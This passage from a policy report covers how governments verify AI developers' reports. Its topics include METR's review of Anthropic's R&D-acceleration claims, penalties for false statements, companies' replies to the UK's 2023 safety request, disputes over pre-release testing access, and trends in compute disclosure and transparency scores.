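NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's programme seemed much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but welcomed the choice of assessors, and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to let them in.

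Apollo Research wants assessors to confirm or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. This approach would suit a training-run report well. In the specimen report, an assessor could repeat the test in which the data filter removed 96% of the planted papers, read the results of the outside security test, and check the logs to see whether the developer paused when the hacking score reached 50%.

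### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had a claim of this kind to check in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version was less definite, adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low.

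METR questioned the public wording in November. Using figures from the private version, it calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research.

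The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two. No consistency check would have flagged it, and a law against false statements might not have applied. METR could question the wording because it had read both versions and had the underlying data.

METR's own estimate was also uncertain. In its main assessment, it judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

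Readers can't easily judge these figures for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

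Anthropic's reason is serious, because details of how a company speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. But another expert might have read the evidence differently, and the public can't find out whether one would. A government with a legal right to the full version could ask for a second opinion without publishing those details.

In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's evidence, writing that the section on automated research in the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions. Officials can have too little reason to believe a report even when it contains no false statements.

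### Penalties for false statements

The penalty for a false report depends heavily on where the developer files it.

| Jurisdiction | Maximum penalty for the company |
|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| European Union | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| United Kingdom | None specific to AI reports |

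The EU can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. People who knowingly lied in a report under Biden's order could also have faced up to five years in prison, because a general federal law prohibits false statements to the government.

A $1 million fine is small for a frontier developer, adding less than 1% to the example run's estimated cost of $144 million. If the developer thought it had a one-in-ten chance of being caught lying, the expected fine would be $100,000. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million, which would be worth avoiding even at those odds. The American states rely more on the damage a proven lie would do to a company's reputation.

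Penalties are easiest to apply to false statements of fact. If a developer reports 25,000 chips but its provider billed it for 37,500, officials can prove that the figure was wrong, and the company's emails may show whether it knew. A forecast is dishonest only if the developer didn't believe it. Officials could make this easier to prove by requiring developers to submit their small models' results with the first report, before anyone knows how the large model will perform.

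### Before training and after it

Most of the evidence that could prove a report false doesn't exist yet when officials receive the first version. The table compares what they could check when the specimen report arrives on 29 January 2027 with what they could check once training ends on 29 June.

| Entry | On 29 January | After 29 June |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The rental contract and a visit to the site | Allocation logs and bills |
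| Compute | Whether the planned figures agree | Training logs and meter readings |
| Hacking score | Results from small models | Tests of the finished model |
| Security | The outside test from December | Records of who had access to the weights |
| Promise to pause at 50% | Whether it is clear enough to enforce | Whether the developer kept it |

In January, a developer could report a planned run of 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP while intending to do one twice as large on the same chips. The contract might show that it had rented the chips for longer than the reported run needed, but the developer could say it wanted the extra time for experiments, which might well be true. By July, the logs and bills would show how long the run had lasted.

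By then it would be too late to stop the run, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. Companies routinely delete old logs and saved checkpoints because they take up a lot of storage. A government that wants to check a report afterwards should therefore specify, before training starts, which records (including hourly power readings) the developer and its provider must keep and for how long.

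## What developers have disclosed in practice

Leading AI companies publish long documents about finished models and have often let British officials test models before release. They have disclosed much less about training runs that are planned or under way, and most of those with closed models publish less about compute than they did before 2023. Some may be telling governments more in private, which makes the voluntary approach hard to judge from outside.

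### The answers to the UK's request

The UK government's 2023 request for safety policies covered nine areas, including model reporting and information sharing, and seven companies replied.

On model reporting, the companies mostly described documents for customers and the public. OpenAI (2023) said it published a "system card" for each new system it deployed. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) cited the model cards in the company's technical papers and said the company was considering what else to include. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) described the explanatory notes the company wrote for its cloud customers and its plan for an annual transparency report. The equivalent part of Meta's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) mainly listed documents the company had released with its Llama 2 model.

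In these passages, none of the four companies offered to notify the government before a training run, and none gave its planned compute or the location of its chips. Elsewhere in its reply, Microsoft did identify itself as a compute provider, mentioning that OpenAI was developing new models on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers.

Google DeepMind was considering an internal process similar to training-run reporting. Before training, staff would assign a model to a risk category by comparing its projected performance with that of similar models. During training, they would check that its performance wasn't significantly exceeding the projection. Officials would want both the forecast and the result, but the company mentioned "disclosures to appropriate stakeholders" only as a possible measure for riskier models.

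OpenAI had a joint safety board with Microsoft that reviewed decisions to deploy the most capable models, but not decisions to train them. Its reviews therefore also came too late to produce a justification for starting a training run.

The companies had some excuse for leaving things out. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* dates its letter to 5 October, three weeks before the government published its detailed list. The companies were answering nine broad questions, so omitting a data centre's address wasn't a refusal to disclose it.

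### How researchers scored the answers

In a review published by Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six of the companies' replies with the 42 practices in the government's paper. A group of 15 researchers gave each company two points for a practice it met, one for a practice it might meet and none for a practice it did not meet. At least two people checked each score. The group then converted each company's total, out of a maximum of 84 points, to a percentage and a grade.

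| Company | Score | Grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Little about collecting and auditing training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Policy on responsible scaling not yet published |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Scaling policy not yet published |
| Amazon | 58% | E | No mention of model cards or of sharing more with governments |
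| Meta | 48% | F | Security of weights and prevention of misuse |

The scores show reasonably well how much of the government's list each company had addressed, but they are a poor guide to training-run reporting. Reporting on a model before, during and after training is a single practice in the UK paper, so a company that ignored it would lose only two of the 84 points. A company could also score 50% by being vague enough to earn a "maybe" for every practice.

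Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues found that no company did particularly well on sharing information with government authorities, and none met the practice of inviting outsiders to assess its training data. Every company met the practice of conducting safety research, but the reviewers thought the wording of that practice might be too broad.

Meta had the lowest score but had published the most useful figures about compute. Its Llama 2 paper gave the largest model's size (70 billion parameters), the amount of training data (two trillion tokens) and the chip-hours used. Anyone could calculate from the first two figures that pre-training took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI scored 26 percentage points higher but had published none of these figures for GPT-4.

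The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, assessed both the government's requests and the companies' replies in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). The reviewer considered most of the requests fine but thought the company policies left some key priorities unaddressed.

### Promises of early access

The companies also promised to let the government examine their models. After Sunak announced "early or priority access" in June 2023, TNW's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share.

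At Bletchley in November 2023, governments and companies agreed to work together on AI safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the participants. Sunak said companies shouldn't "mark their own homework", but the agreement was non-binding, according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023).

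A dispute followed within months. The AI Safety Newsletter summarised a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the UK institute their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter described as the most powerful model then available to the public, without first giving the institute time to test it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

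The AI Security Institute's first published test results were for models that were already public, according to its *Fourth progress report* of May 2024. This is consistent with Politico's account but doesn't confirm it, because the institute could also have tested unreleased models and kept the results private.

Access later improved. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public versions and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In some ways this was better than a report, because the researchers could try to break the safeguards themselves.

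A year later, on 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access, although comparable American organisations had it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* credited this news to the Financial Times and noted that Anthropic had not explained the decision. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. But on 25 September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company.

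The Financial Times described Mythos 5.1 as the first major model that a company had kept from the institute before launch. That claim is hard to reconcile with the reports about Claude 3, or with the Commons science committee's finding in 2024 that the institute had lacked access to some models. Ministers could clear this up but have declined to. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their latest models before release, Narayan answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the subject, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

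Commentators disagreed about the lesson of Mythos 5.1. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more refusals, because the US government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. Both could be right. The US had restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in June, cutting off foreign users, and a British law couldn't have overridden that. A voluntary promise gives even less protection than a law, since the company can also withdraw it.

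All of these disputes concerned models that already existed. Even if every company had kept its promise, the institute could have tested each model before release without any notice of the training run that produced it.

### The Seoul commitments and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and four joined later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published a frontier safety policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). IBM and Inflection AI are signatories in AGORA's text of the commitments but were not on METR's list.

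Before the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) described what the company had done, including publishing its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Most of the leading American companies kept their promise to publish a policy, which is an achievement for a voluntary agreement. These policies are general, so officials would still need facts about each training run.

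In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro, in an open letter released by the campaign group PauseAI UK. Google had made the model available on 25 March. It published a short model card on 16 April and more detailed results on 28 April, 34 days after the release.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK institute, had examined the model. But it told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after release. In April, a Google manager had said the safety report was missing because the release was experimental.

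The delay defeated much of the purpose of a safety report, since the public was already using the model. It is less clear whether the delay broke the commitments, which set no deadline for publishing a report on a particular model. The signatories had also promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing risks, so a company could comply by saying that they weren't. A promise with a date and a named recipient would have been much easier to enforce, even if only by public criticism.

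### Why companies stopped publishing compute

Leading developers used to publish most of what officials would need to calculate a model's training compute. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave 175 billion parameters, 300 billion training tokens and training compute of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM gave the model's size, the amount of data, the number of chips and their utilisation.

OpenAI departed from its earlier practice in March 2023, when it left the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset out of its GPT-4 technical report. The report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, but that he expected safety to matter more later. In May 2023, Google withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2.

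Competition explains well why developers began to disclose less. By 2023 a better language model could earn billions of dollars, and once OpenAI had stopped publishing, companies that continued would have given away information without getting any back. Copyright lawsuits gave them another reason to say little about training data.

Companies that let anyone download their models' weights have less to keep secret, because outsiders can count the parameters. Meta published a compute figure for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 that December. As a result, the best public figures are now often for models that are not the most capable.

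Epoch AI keeps a public database of training compute, but for leading closed models it usually has to rely on estimates, such as about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. These estimates have become harder to make as post-training has grown. In December 2026, Anthropic said that most of its models that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which gave only an upper limit.

### Scores for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford University, measures what developers make public. Its researchers score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering training data, compute, risk tests, how people use the model and other subjects. The average score was 37 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 41 in December 2025. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

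The fall of 17 points exaggerates the change, because the researchers revised the indicators and assessed a different set of companies. Nine companies appear in both of the last two editions, and their average fell from about 55 to 49. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, while the average for the other eight fell from 54 to about 44. This comparison is also inexact because some of the questions changed, but it suggests that most of these companies did no better than before.

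| Company | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |

IBM ranked first in the index but was not on METR's list of companies with a frontier safety policy. A company can be open about how it built a model without having published a plan for catastrophic risks, and the reverse is also common, so officials who want both kinds of information have to ask for both.

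A developer's answers to a government can remain useful for years. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the index's 2025 edition, cites OpenAI's 2023 reply to the British government as evidence of how websites can block the company's web crawler.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on safety as well as openness. Seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored highest. The institute also sent companies a survey that included questions about internal deployment and outside testing before release. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A government that sent out a voluntary form might well get the same result, with answers from the companies it already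 knew most about.

### What the binding rules have produced

Biden's order led to some reporting. The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had required developers of the most powerful systems to report. Developers gave the department their answers in confidence, so outsiders can't tell how complete they were or whether officials acted on them before Trump revoked the order.

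California's SB 53 has led to public documents. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for companies' policies on reporting serious incidents and recorded "No information found" for OpenAI's framework (*Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework with sections on model reporting and on reporting incidents to outsiders. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* announcement describes the document as "focused on specific regulatory obligations", which CIO Dive identified as SB 53 and the EU's code of practice.

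This is fairly good evidence that the laws changed what OpenAI published, although the company may already have had an unpublished incident policy. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI now reports more, because a framework describes what a company will do, and the Midas Project has accused OpenAI of not following its own.

California is also still working out how to apply the law. In November 2026, Ziosi and the Carnegie co-authors listed several choices the state had to make at the start, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. The state's first annual summary of incidents is due in January 2027, so it is too early to say how many incidents companies have reported.

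The EU's rules should eventually produce more public evidence. The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training content and the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The list would show which models the Commission knew about, but not when providers gave notice or how much compute they reported. Officials have been able to impose fines only since August 2026, so an enforcement record has had little time to build up.

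### What private reporting hides

Governments may have figures even where none are public. The table separates what each arrangement makes public from what governments may have on file.

| Arrangement | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Some test results, and companies' own statements | Which models it received, when and in what form |
| US order, 2023 to 2025 | The subjects companies had to report on | Companies' answers |
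| California | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Summaries of internal risk and individual incident reports |
| European Union | Summaries of training content and a list of models | Notices of training runs, compute figures and full safety reports |

Companies also share information privately with one another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how they used the agreement.

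The terms of co-operation are sometimes secret. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the Trump administration declined to publish its AI security framework, and that organisations from both the left and the right asked for its release. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell whether a company that shares little is breaking a promise or was never asked to share more.

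A government could remove much of this uncertainty without revealing what companies told it. Each year, it could publish which developers it had asked for reports, which had replied, and whether the replies were on time and complete. If the British government had done this since the Bletchley summit, the public would know whether Mythos 5.1 was the first model withheld from government testers.
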